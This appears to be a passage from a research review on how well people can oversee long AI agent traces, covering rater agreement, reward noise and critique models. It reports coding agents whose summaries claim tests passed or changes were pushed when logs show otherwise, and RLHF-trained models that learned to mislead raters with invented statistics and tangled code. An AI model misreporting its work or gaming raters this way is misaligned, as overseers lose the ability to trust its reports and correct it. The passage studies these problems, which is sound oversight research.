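Most participants who missed silent defects had done some checking. They went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but many of their extra checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the code had to add up members' charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

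In 23 of the 43 failures, participants made only general, uninformative checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognise what it meant. Reading every line or even running a test does not help much if the person has not thought about what could be wrong.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked for physical signs of attention, using smart glasses that tracked participants' gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. The watch measures did not differ reliably between correct, silently flawed and visibly failing code, or between silent defects that people fixed and those they did not. Gaze differed somewhat between fixed and unfixed defects across the whole group, but the pattern disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures. After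 allowing for time, participants typed and moved the cursor about as much on silently flawed code as on correct code.

Time spent on a task was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the defect, so the difference does not mean that participants would have caught the defects they missed if they had spent five more minutes.

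A visible failure may make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The evidence is weak, because only six people were in the second group and the mix of tasks differed between the two. If the same effect occurs within a trace, people would be less likely to notice an error after a long run of correct steps than right after a visible failure.

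### What agents leave out of their summaries

Coding agents usually write a summary when they finish, and a rater could avoid most of the reading if that summary were reliable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these summaries with the logs from 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to about 9% of the actions. The researchers also gave a language model only the summary and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading, writing or running a command. Its lists scored 0.20 on average against the real log, where 1 would be a perfect match.

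A summary should omit details its reader does not need, such as a list of opened files when a developer wants to know whether a bug is gone. An unsupported claim is more serious than an omission. One agent reported that all tests passed, although it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but the log contained no push command.

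We don't know how common such claims are. A language model labeled 35% of claims unsupported, but its labels were unreliable. In a sample of 99 claims, it labeled 67% as supported by the log, while a person checking the same claims by hand found support for 36%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the 35% figure. The 36% figure does not describe summaries in general either, because the sample contained only claims that simple matching rules could not settle.

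They also tested whether summaries resemble what the agent had planned more than what it did. They turned the plan $P$, the log $L$ and the report $R$ (the agent's summary) into sequences of action types and calculated

$$\text{Rep} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R, P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R, L)}{|R|}$$

$\text{LCS}$ is the length of the longest series of action types that two sequences share in the same order, and $|R|$ is the length of the report. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports doing all three. All three reported actions match the plan but only two match the log, so the index is 3/3 − 2/3 = +1/3.

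The median index was zero, so summaries did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation comes from the formula, because if an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything the summary shares with the plan also appears in the log, and the index cannot be positive. The finding still calls for caution, because readers most need an accurate summary when the agent has departed from its plan.

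### Too much detail or too little

The full trace contains the evidence, but people find it overwhelming. Participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues called the text and screenshots repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing the moment when something happened. A summary is easy to read, but it can hide errors like the one that decided the aquarium task, where each step looked reasonable but one number was a guess.

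The specification only partly avoids this. It directs readers to what a correct answer needs, and people caught the most errors with it, but several found it confusing without an account of what the agent had done. People went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, compared with four with the flowchart and two with the linked text. They also took longer with the specification, at almost 9 minutes per answer compared with 6.5 for the other two. It seems to have helped people decide what to read without removing the need to read it.

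### Better displays and help from models

Tests of two newer trace viewers provide the best evidence that good design can solve the problem. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's work as a branching diagram and highlights errors in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about parts of real coding sessions, half with VibeTrace and half with a plain log. They got 95% right with VibeTrace and 76% with the log, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of another viewer with eight people. Accuracy was 93% with the new viewer and 80% with an existing dashboard, and the average time per question fell from 145 seconds to 90.

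These gains are larger than those in the Magentic-UI study, and the VibeTrace questions included finding errors and explaining their causes. But the participants had an easier job than a rater does. They knew from each question what to look for, and in the AgentGUI quiz they also knew where to look. A rater giving a verdict doesn't know whether a trace contains an error. Highlighting also works best for failures that the software reports. In one VibeTrace session, the red steps were a rate limit, a command that was too long and an invalid tool call. The estimated aquarium price would not have triggered a warning.

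Searching the trace also helps only when the rater already suspects a specific error, such as a price that the agent may have invented.

Another option is to let a model read the trace and explain it. Before building VibeTrace, Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users, who were wary of summaries written by agents and preferred a record of observable actions. Even so, the user in the session with the three red steps learned the root cause by opening the summary at the end instead of following every step.

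A separate model's account of the work might be more honest than the agent's own, but it can also be wrong. The model that checked claims for Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich was far too lenient, and the Hugging Face investigators could not fully trust their analysis agents either. Raters who only confirm errors that a model has flagged, as in *Counsel*, may never look at the errors the model missed. Model-written critiques raise the same problem when the rater lacks the expertise to check them.

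In the Annotrace tool, a model labels each step before the rater does, and the rater can overrule it. Two models gave the same label in 91% of 22 cases, but both could miss the same errors, and Huang and colleagues did not test whether people label more accurately with the tool. A rater who sees the model's label first may accept it without checking. The annotators of *LongRCA Bench* used models more cautiously. They used model-written summaries only to find their way around a trace. The summaries did not judge what caused the failure, and annotators had to support every label with the original steps. This seems sensible, although it saves less reading.

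*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists other remedies, including interfaces that direct attention and reviews that group related actions together. It also treats oversight quality as something to measure. A laboratory could do this by mixing traces with known errors into a rater's work and counting how many of those errors the rater catches. This would show how common misses are and which raters need more training, though it would not prevent misses.

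### Users and paid raters

The experiments with Magentic-UI and the Python tasks tested people as users, who want to get on with their work, so a paid rater might do better. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt low-stakes and that a serious task would have deserved more checking. Participants in the third Magentic-UI study spent just under four minutes per answer, while the annotators in TRAIL spent 30 to 40 minutes per trace.

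Raters can also learn. In the Python study, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% after seeing how their solutions had performed. More of their checks then addressed the actual requirements, though they did not check more often. Practice and suspicion may explain some of the improvement, and a laboratory can give its raters practice and encourage them to be suspicious. Skill also helped. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people.

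Raters' confidence barely changed after the feedback. A lab that asked for a second opinion only when a rater felt unsure would therefore miss many errors.

Users know what they wanted, which gives them one advantage over raters. In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was enough. A rater who did not set the task has to guess whether an omission like that matters. Raters also judge one trace after another, most of them routine, which might wear down their attention in a way that a one-hour experiment cannot show.

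A trained rater with half an hour and a clear list of requirements would probably accept fewer than 11 wrong answers out of 24. None of these experiments measured how many known errors such a rater would miss in a 150-step trace.

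## When raters agree with each other and when they do not

Nobody knows the right label for most long traces, so researchers often cannot count a rater's mistakes directly. Instead, they have two people label the same trace and check whether the labels match. How often they match depends heavily on what the raters are asked. Raters with written criteria usually agree about whether an attempt succeeded, but they often disagree about which step caused a failure.

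### Agreement on verdicts

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how computer-use agents recover from their own mistakes in tasks such as ordering goods, sending email and filling in calendars. Ten graduate students in AI judged the attempts by reading the instruction, actions and screenshots, then marking each rubric item as met or not met. An attempt counted as complete only if it met every item. For three of the agents, a second student independently judged 30% of the attempts.

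The students agreed on 97.7% of attempts by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 89.2% by EvoCUA-32B and 98.6% by OpenCUA-72B. These percentages are hard to compare, because a weak agent fails nearly every time, and two people who always answered "incomplete" would agree nearly every time too. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at their usual rates without looking at the attempts. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For OpenCUA-72B, kappa was 0.86, which implies that chance would have produced about 90% agreement. For EvoCUA-32B, kappa was 0.77 and chance agreement only about 53%. The two agents differ by more than nine percentage points in raw agreement and by 0.09 in kappa.

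Two of the three results may be wrong. The published figures for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and EvoCUA-32B match, after rounding, the ones Hu and colleagues give for agreement between people and a model judge, even though that comparison had a different design. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence.

In *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), two annotators independently labelled 216 attempts as safe, unsafe or failed to run, without seeing a model judge's verdicts. They agreed on 210, or 97.2%. The paper gives no kappa, but the model judge rated roughly a third of such attempts as safe. If the annotators did the same, chance agreement would be about 56% and kappa about 0.94.

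The annotators worked from written criteria for each case. In one case, a user asks the agent to book theatre seats for "the product leads" using the office credentials. Under the criteria, the agent must notice before booking that it has no list of names and that several accounts fit the description. An annotator who knows this only needs to check the trace to see whether the agent asked before it booked.

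Much of the judging had therefore happened before the annotators started, when language models drafted the criteria and human experts reviewed them. If a criterion left out a danger, both annotators would probably overlook it and still agree. People agree less when the question is vaguer. WebGPT's contractors, who compared answers for overall usefulness, agreed 73% of the time.

### Agreement on the faulty step

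For LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues had 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science look for the origin of failures. The benchmark contains 1,140 failed attempts, averaging 156 steps, from five sources covering software repair, terminal work, travel planning, websites and other everyday applications. Travel planning accounts for 685 of the attempts.

The students knew that each attempt had failed and could see the result of the original evaluation. They named the agent or role responsible and the root step, which was the earliest recorded step that introduced a decisive error nobody repaired. Rules covered the difficult cases. For example, if an agent faithfully carried out a faulty instruction, the instruction was the root step.

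The students first practised on 100 attempts. In the main round, two or three students independently labelled each of 294 attempts, which gave 310 pairs of labels.

| Pairs of labels | Same step | 1–5 steps apart | 6–20 steps apart | More than 20 steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 310 pairs | 40.3% | 10.0% | 11.6% | 38.1% |
| 205 pairs blaming the same role | 59.0% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 24.4% |
| 105 pairs blaming different roles | 3.8% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 64.8% |
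| 296 pairs from the practice round | 24.7% | 13.2% | 15.5% | 46.6% |

Near misses explain few of the disagreements. Of the 185 pairs that named different steps, only 31 named steps within five of each other. In about a third of all pairs, the students blamed different roles. Even so, 40.3% agreement is far better than guessing. Two people picking steps at random from a 156-step trace would match less than 1% of the time, so the students were responding to something in the traces.

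Agreement was higher in the main round than in the practice round. Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues improved how students searched the trace and recorded evidence but kept the same definition of a root step. Practice probably helped, but the attempts also differed between rounds. The 40.3% agreement covers only the attempts that more than one student labelled in the main round, and agreement on the rest of the benchmark may differ.

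Two experts later settled the disagreements using the original records and the students' written reasons. After a final check of 1,200 attempts, the team removed 60 because the cause remained ambiguous or the label was invalid or poorly supported. The published labels should therefore be better than a single student's. But most attempts in the main round were labeled by only one student, so the final check had no second label to compare with the first.

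### Several steps to blame

One of the travel plans shows how two careful people can disagree. The user wanted a three-day trip to Fort Lauderdale for at most \$1,200. The lodging agent received a list of nightly prices and, at steps 73 to 77, recorded five of them as prices for two nights. The final plan used the property from step 74. A later check corrected another part of the budget but not the lodging price.

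The benchmark's answer is step 73, the first of the wrong records. A reader could also reasonably choose step 74, where the price that ended up in the plan first appeared. Another might choose the check that failed to catch it. The rules exclude the check, but a student has to apply them correctly across 223 steps.

Most failed attempts contain many errors, but most of those errors are later repaired or have no effect. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators inspect every step of 50 failed attempts. All three agreed on 381 errors, an average of 7.6 per attempt. One error in each attempt was decisive. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 205, and 22 had no effect on anything that followed. The remaining 104 lasted until the end, about two per attempt.

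Annotators agreed more on whether a step was wrong (kappa 0.54) than on what effect an error had later (kappa 0.38). The second judgment was harder, and it requires a rater to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

Some faults have no single location. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes a TRAIL trace in which an agent had to find two airflow figures in a YouTube video and eventually invented them. Of the four problems TRAIL's annotators recorded, one was a badly formatted tool call, which is easy to locate. Two others were poor searching and a failure to adapt after repeated errors, which a reader can see only across many steps.

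Perhaps researchers are wrong to expect one answer when they ask which step caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports on three experts with 5 to more than 10 years of experience in AI, recruited after interviews and trial annotations. They independently read 289 runs by teams of agents and could blame as many steps as they liked. Of the steps that anyone blamed, 56.1% were blamed by only one expert, 27.8% by two, and 16.2% by all three. These figures imply that when one expert blamed a step, each of the others also blamed it only about 48% of the time, on average.

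According to the paper, the experts disagreed because they had different ideas of how the task should have gone. An expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will blame the decision to start with code, while one who considers code a reasonable start will blame a later mistake in the program. Both can be right, because changing either step might have let the attempt succeed.

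This is a good reason not to count all disagreement as human error. It does not fully explain the disagreement in LongRCA Bench, where the rules told students to pick the earliest decisive error, but applying those rules still depended on the students' opinions of what the agent should have done.

### Cases that researchers leave out

Other studies report much higher agreement on the decisive step. Qi and colleagues had three people annotate each failed attempt in their benchmark. For 400 customer-service attempts, which averaged 29 steps, any two annotators named the same step 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.91. For 86 coding attempts, which averaged 120 steps, they named the same step about 67% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.67.

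The team originally annotated 110 coding attempts but dropped 24 because all three annotators chose different steps, leaving no majority label. Dropping them is sensible for a benchmark, but it raises the published agreement. With three pairs of annotators per attempt, the 86 retained attempts have 258 pairs, of which about 172, or 67%, matched. Including the 72 pairs from the dropped attempts, none of which matched, lowers agreement to about 172 out of 330, or 52%. All three annotators agreed on only about 43 of the original 110 attempts.

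The annotators also saw suggestions from three language models before they chose a step. The final coding labels matched the individual models' suggestions in 31% to 56% of cases, so the annotators did not simply copy any one model. But two people who read the same suggestion may be more likely to choose that step than people who see only the trace, which would also increase agreement.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTracer*, measured a kappa of 0.73 between annotators on a random 15% of their coding attempts. The annotators, who were the paper's authors, had a correct solution to each task and could run the code to settle ambiguous cases. They followed a fixed procedure, working back from the failed test to the step that produced the error, then to the earlier decision behind that step, and so on until they reached a step with no faulty decision before it. Each annotator judged many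 attempts at the same task, so they knew the task well.

A laboratory could prepare its raters this way, but someone would first need to solve every task. It could also discard disputed attempts, much as the 2017 experiments discarded "can't tell" answers. The remaining labels would be cleaner, but the laboratory would have paid for ratings it could not use. If people disagree most about difficult attempts, the agent would also learn little from those attempts.

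### Longer traces and other differences

These studies seem to show that people agree less as traces get longer.

| Study | What people decided | Average length | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Whether the attempt was complete | About 60 steps | 89–99% |
| Qi and colleagues, customer service | Decisive step | 29 steps | 91% |
| Li and colleagues | Decisive step | 20–44 steps, depending on the agent | Kappa 0.73 |
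| Qi and colleagues, coding | Decisive step | 120 steps | 67%, or 52% with the dropped attempts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Decisive step | 156 steps | 40% |

The studies differ in more than trace length. The annotators ranged from students to benchmark authors, and only some had correct solutions or suggestions from models. The studies also divide traces into steps differently, so 100 steps in one may contain as much as 50 in another. The two results from Qi and colleagues are the closest comparison, because they used the same annotation rules for both sets. But the longer attempts involved code, which may be harder to judge at any length.

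To isolate the effect of length, researchers would need to have the same annotators rate traces of different lengths from similar tasks. None of these studies did this. The results are consistent with longer traces causing disagreement, but they do not show how large the effect is.

The jobs also differ in the number of possible answers. Raters who are unsure about a verdict still have a good chance of matching each other, but a match is less likely when they are unsure about the root step, because they have dozens of steps to choose from. So the drop from 97% to 40% doesn't mean that people understood one kind of trace more than twice as well as the other.

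### What random errors cost

Suppose a rater gives each attempt a pass or a fail and gets it wrong with probability $e$, whatever the attempt is like. If a pass earns a reward of 1, right attempts earn $1-e$ on average and wrong attempts earn $e$. The difference between them, which is what the agent learns from, shrinks from 1 to

$$(1 - e) - e = 1 - 2e$$

A smaller difference takes more labels to detect. The random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many. In general, the number of labels grows by a factor of about

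$$\frac{1}{(1 - 2e)^2}$$

We can estimate $e$ from agreement if we assume that two raters are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. With two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so agreement $a$ is

$$a = (1 - e)^2 + e^2$$

At 73% agreement, each rater's error rate $e$ is about 16%. This is slightly above the earlier minimum of 13.5% because independent raters sometimes make the same mistake. The reward difference shrinks to 0.68, and training needs about 2.2 times as many labels.

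For example, suppose a change in training raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 55%. Perfect raters would see a gain of 5 percentage points, while raters who are right 84% of the time would see only 3.4. With perfect raters, a laboratory would need about 800 attempts before the change and 800 after it to make the gain twice as large as its standard error. With the less accurate raters, it would need about 1,740 of each.

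The two formulas combine into a simpler one because $(1-2e)^2 = 2a - 1$. At 97% agreement, training needs about 6% more labels. At 88%, the level reached by the graduate students who judged phone-operating agents, it needs about 30% more, and at 60% it needs five times as many. If right and wrong answers are equally common, raters who agree only half the time supply no information.

Disagreement between raters multiplies the cost of reading. In the earlier budget, 20,000 comparisons of traces that take five hours each to read cost \$20 million. If that budget assumed perfect raters, 73% agreement would raise it to about \$43 million, which is expensive but doesn't make learning from people impossible.

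The algorithm can also allow for random mistakes, as the 2017 method did. If raters err 16% of the time, the predicted probability becomes $0.68\,\hat P + 0.16$.

In LongRCA Bench, random differences between raters averaged out. Zhang and colleagues used the benchmark to rank six automated methods for finding the root step. They then replaced the settled labels for the 294 attempts with labels chosen at random from individual students, and repeated this 10,000 times. The same method ranked first every time. The students' labels were therefore good enough together to identify the best method, even though they were too inconsistent to trust for a single attempt.

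The factor of 2.2 can exaggerate the harm. When two answers are nearly equally good, raters will often disagree, and choosing the worse one does little harm. The Bradley-Terry model already predicts disagreement on such close pairs. The comparisons behind WebGPT's 73% probably include many of them, so its raters may have made fewer serious mistakes than the calculation suggests.

An overall agreement rate can also hide attempts that raters cannot judge at all. If half the attempts were easy and everyone judged them correctly, while the other half were so hard that people guessed, overall agreement would be 75%, close to WebGPT's figure. But on the hard half, the reward difference would be zero, and collecting more labels would not help.

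### Errors that raters share

Extra labels remove random errors because different raters make different mistakes. If three independent raters are each right 84% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 84% of the time, and comparing their labels doesn't reveal the errors because the raters always agree.

Raters can easily make the same error. They may all trust a confident summary, miss a change that is missing from the trace, or know too little to see that a result is wrong. A rubric's vague criteria and missing requirements affect everyone who uses it. In the extreme case, two raters who approve everything agree 100% of the time, but the agent learns nothing from their ratings.

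Shared errors are also more dangerous in training than random ones. When every rater makes the same mistake, they reward the same behaviour each time, so even a small error can grow as the agent learns to exploit it. Random errors, even larger ones, mostly slow learning, because the agent cannot exploit a mistake that no behaviour makes more likely.

Agreement between people and a model can be misleading for the same reason. Hu and colleagues compared human verdicts with those of a model judge on 80 tasks and found five disagreements, all cases where people passed the agent and the model failed it. They treat the people as correct and conclude that the judge is slightly too strict. But the same pattern would appear if the people had overlooked an unmet requirement. Someone would have to check the files, orders and messages the agent left behind to find out who was right.

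### Rewards for steps and rewards for outcomes

Disagreement about which step is faulty matters most for training that rewards or penalises individual steps. If two students independently look for one correct root step and rarely choose the same wrong step, 40.3% agreement implies each is right about 63% of the time. More than a third of the penalties would then fall on the wrong step, leaving the real mistakes unpenalised and discouraging some harmless actions.

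Step rewards might still be useful despite this. If raters blame a different harmless step each time, then over many attempts the misplaced penalties would spread across different steps, while the correct ones would accumulate on real mistakes. Step rewards also don't always require raters to identify a root step. Raters could instead mark each step as right or wrong, although the kappa of 0.54 for that task suggests that these labels would be noisy too.

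Training on verdicts avoids the problem, because nobody has to name the faulty step. This is less efficient, since a good step in a failed attempt gets no credit, but it works whether the verdicts come from people or from a program.

The 40% figure therefore does little to explain why developers replaced human raters with automatic checks. A test suite that passes or fails the finished code doesn't show which step was faulty either. If developers could still train agents on its results, then disagreement among raters about the faulty step was not what stopped developers from training on human verdicts.

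The high agreement on verdicts also has a limitation, because it comes from tasks with explicit requirements. When people can write requirements that precisely, they can often write a program to check them, so human verdicts may be most consistent on the tasks where developers need them least. Hu and colleagues did both, using the same rubrics to build a program that checks an agent's final results.

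The studies also did not have people compare two long attempts and choose the better one, which is the kind of judgement the 2017 method relied on. Agreement might be high when one attempt succeeded and the other failed, and much lower when both failed in different ways. WebGPT's raters compared only finished answers, so their 73% agreement does not measure how often people would agree after reading two 150-step traces.

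## When the task is beyond the rater's expertise

More time helps a rushed rater make fewer mistakes, but a rater without medical knowledge could study a treatment plan all afternoon and not notice that a dose is dangerously high. That rater has to rely on other signs, such as whether the plan is clearly and confidently written, and so rewards plans that look right. Such raters can agree with one another even when none of them knows the right answer.

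*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes contractors who reviewed ChatGPT's code for OpenAI. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took about 50 minutes per example. Even so, they found substantially fewer deliberately inserted bugs than language models did. The researchers attributed this mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. Even someone who knows Python well may not know the library on which an answer depends.

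Raters with similar backgrounds tend to have the same gaps in knowledge, so they share errors that extra labels cannot average out. Training an agent on their ratings makes these errors more common. Suppose an agent gets 50% of its attempts right, 40% wrong in ways raters notice, and 10% wrong in ways no available rater can notice. Raters then accept a fifth of the wrong attempts. Training penalises only the errors raters notice. If it eliminates those and the other attempts keep their proportions, the agent improves to 83% right and 17% wrong, but raters accept every wrong attempt. If convincing errors are easier to learn than right answers, training may mostly replace visible errors with hidden ones, and the agent may not improve at all.

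### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in real training runs. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on human judgements.) They distinguish three rewards. $R^*$ is actual correctness, $R^{\text{human}}$ is the verdict of a person with limited time, and $R^{\text{train}}$ is an automatic approximation of that verdict used in training. If the approximation misses the same errors as the person, training can raise both $R^{\text{train}}$ and $R^{\text{human}}$ without raising $R^*$.

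The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. A small language model picked one of two answers and argued for it. The raters were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The programming task used problems from the APPS benchmark. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. For each task, raters judged outputs on 250 questions without knowing which outputs came from before training and which from after, and they earned more for correct decisions.

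The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models in separate runs. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different models. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they wrote a check that imitated raters. Because raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the check rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

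| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positives | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. False positives rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading run and 18.3 in programming. These figures cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so its wrong answers to the same questions had become more convincing. In the first reading run, raters ended up doing worse than chance. Raters had not reduced their effort, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests.

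Raters' comments help explain what changed. The trained reading model invented authoritative-sounding statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters stopped trying to follow the code and relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of those. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but tended to fail the rater's first test.

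The programming raters also seem to have made many of the same mistakes, probably because they wrote similar simple tests. Two raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63, while a rater's verdict and correctness had a correlation of only 0.49. If raters made their mistakes independently, correctness would be the only thing linking their verdicts, and the correlation between them would be about 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24, much lower than 0.63.

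The raters on the reading task lacked time more than knowledge. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, and the people who supplied the benchmark's correct answers had no time limit. The study therefore shows what can happen when raters cannot verify an answer, whatever the reason. In the programming run, an automatic check with only two easy tests caused the same problem, so the problem is not limited to human judges.

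### The dispute over the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and argue that faults in the set-up may explain much of the reported effect. In the reading task, the reward model was given the question, both answers and the argument, but not the passage. It could not determine which answer was right, so it could only reward arguments that sounded plausible.

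The model in training was not given enough of the passage either. The code cut each passage to about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the short and full versions, and it rated 86% to 88% of the short ones as lacking the information needed to answer. In their reruns, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the general reward model run with a newer language model that could reason before answering, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to short passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human ratings or rerun the other two settings. They found milder problems in programming, where the experiment code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens,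 which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They write that cutting off long inputs is common outside the richest labs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to simulate a rater with no time to check it. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions this choice.

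The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF misleads people by default, and the increases of 24 and 18 points are poor estimates of what happens in a well-run laboratory. But the results on both sides fit the argument about expertise. Training produced persuasive arguments when the reward model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and right answers when it could check the passage. Wen and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained directly on correctness, which improved the answers and made the remaining wrong ones much less misleading. The risk in practice depends mainly on how often real raters are as unable to check answers as a reward model that has not seen the passage. It also depends on whether the agent can find the right answer, because an agent that can't has no honest way to earn the reward.

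Both teams studied single answers, so applying their results to trajectories is an inference. A long trajectory has more steps that a rater may not understand, but it also contains more evidence, such as error messages and test results. A rater who lacks the knowledge to interpret that evidence may not benefit from it.

### Hiring experts

The obvious remedy is to hire raters who know the subject. OpenAI did this for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, including law, nursing, finance and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled finished work by models and by a human professional.

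Each comparison took over an hour on average. An expert grading a task for the first time needed 109 minutes, worth \$86 at typical wages, while doing the task from scratch took 404 minutes and cost \$361. Checking took about a quarter as long as doing the work, even though the experts did not read a trace. At \$86 each, 20,000 reviews would cost about \$1.7 million. Each occupation also needs its own experts, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the people who applied to contribute tasks.

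Experts often disagreed too. Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time on average, close to the 73% for WebGPT's contractors, with ties counted the same way. Two people who chose at random between the model's work, the professional's work and a tie would score 56%, or 50% if they never chose a tie.

The 70.8% does not show that the experts lacked knowledge, because they also considered style, format and relevance, and two good reports can be hard to rank. But when other experts reviewed tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional, they thought the model's work was better in about 23% of cases. They rated roughly 29% of the losing pieces as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic. An expert's preference is therefore a noisy measure of which report is better, but experts may agree more on whether a report is dangerous to use, which is often more important.

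An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. Experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, so the grader's agreement was only two-thirds to three-quarters as far above random choice as theirs. The grader also agreed with experts less often when it judged strong OpenAI models, and the researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because it could not grade them reliably. They still recommend human experts. GDPval therefore shows that people can judge long professional tasks if they have the right background and an hour or two for each piece of work.

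### Critiques written by models

Another remedy is to let a model point out problems and leave the decision to a person. McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that critiques code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique mentioned it, even if they would otherwise have missed it. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT.

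On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. Contractors who started from a CriticGPT draft wrote more thorough critiques than those who worked alone, and their critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. They deleted some of CriticGPT's comments but rarely added any.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This is encouraging, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some reviewers may also have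 accepted a mistaken critique.

The code was usually short, and CriticGPT did not have to navigate a project with many files, as coding agents must. McAleese and colleagues also did not train a model on the improved ratings. They acknowledge that critics might remove some human biases but add new ones, and that consistent new biases could make training worse.

Newer experiments suggest that people have trouble using such help when the model is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, recruited more than 420 people without specialist knowledge. On 122 questions for which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, people answered 28.4% correctly without help. When they saw the model's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each, they answered 38.3% correctly, about the same as the model alone (37.7%). Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage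 points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, an increase that could be due to chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

How much help raters get can also matter. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a fact-checking experiment, raters who saw a model's judgement with its evidence and reasoning did worse when the model was wrong than they did unaided. Raters who saw only search results did about as well as they did without help, perhaps because they ignored the results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, includes model critiques as a way to strengthen human raters but notes that a persuasive explanation could lead raters to always defer to the model.

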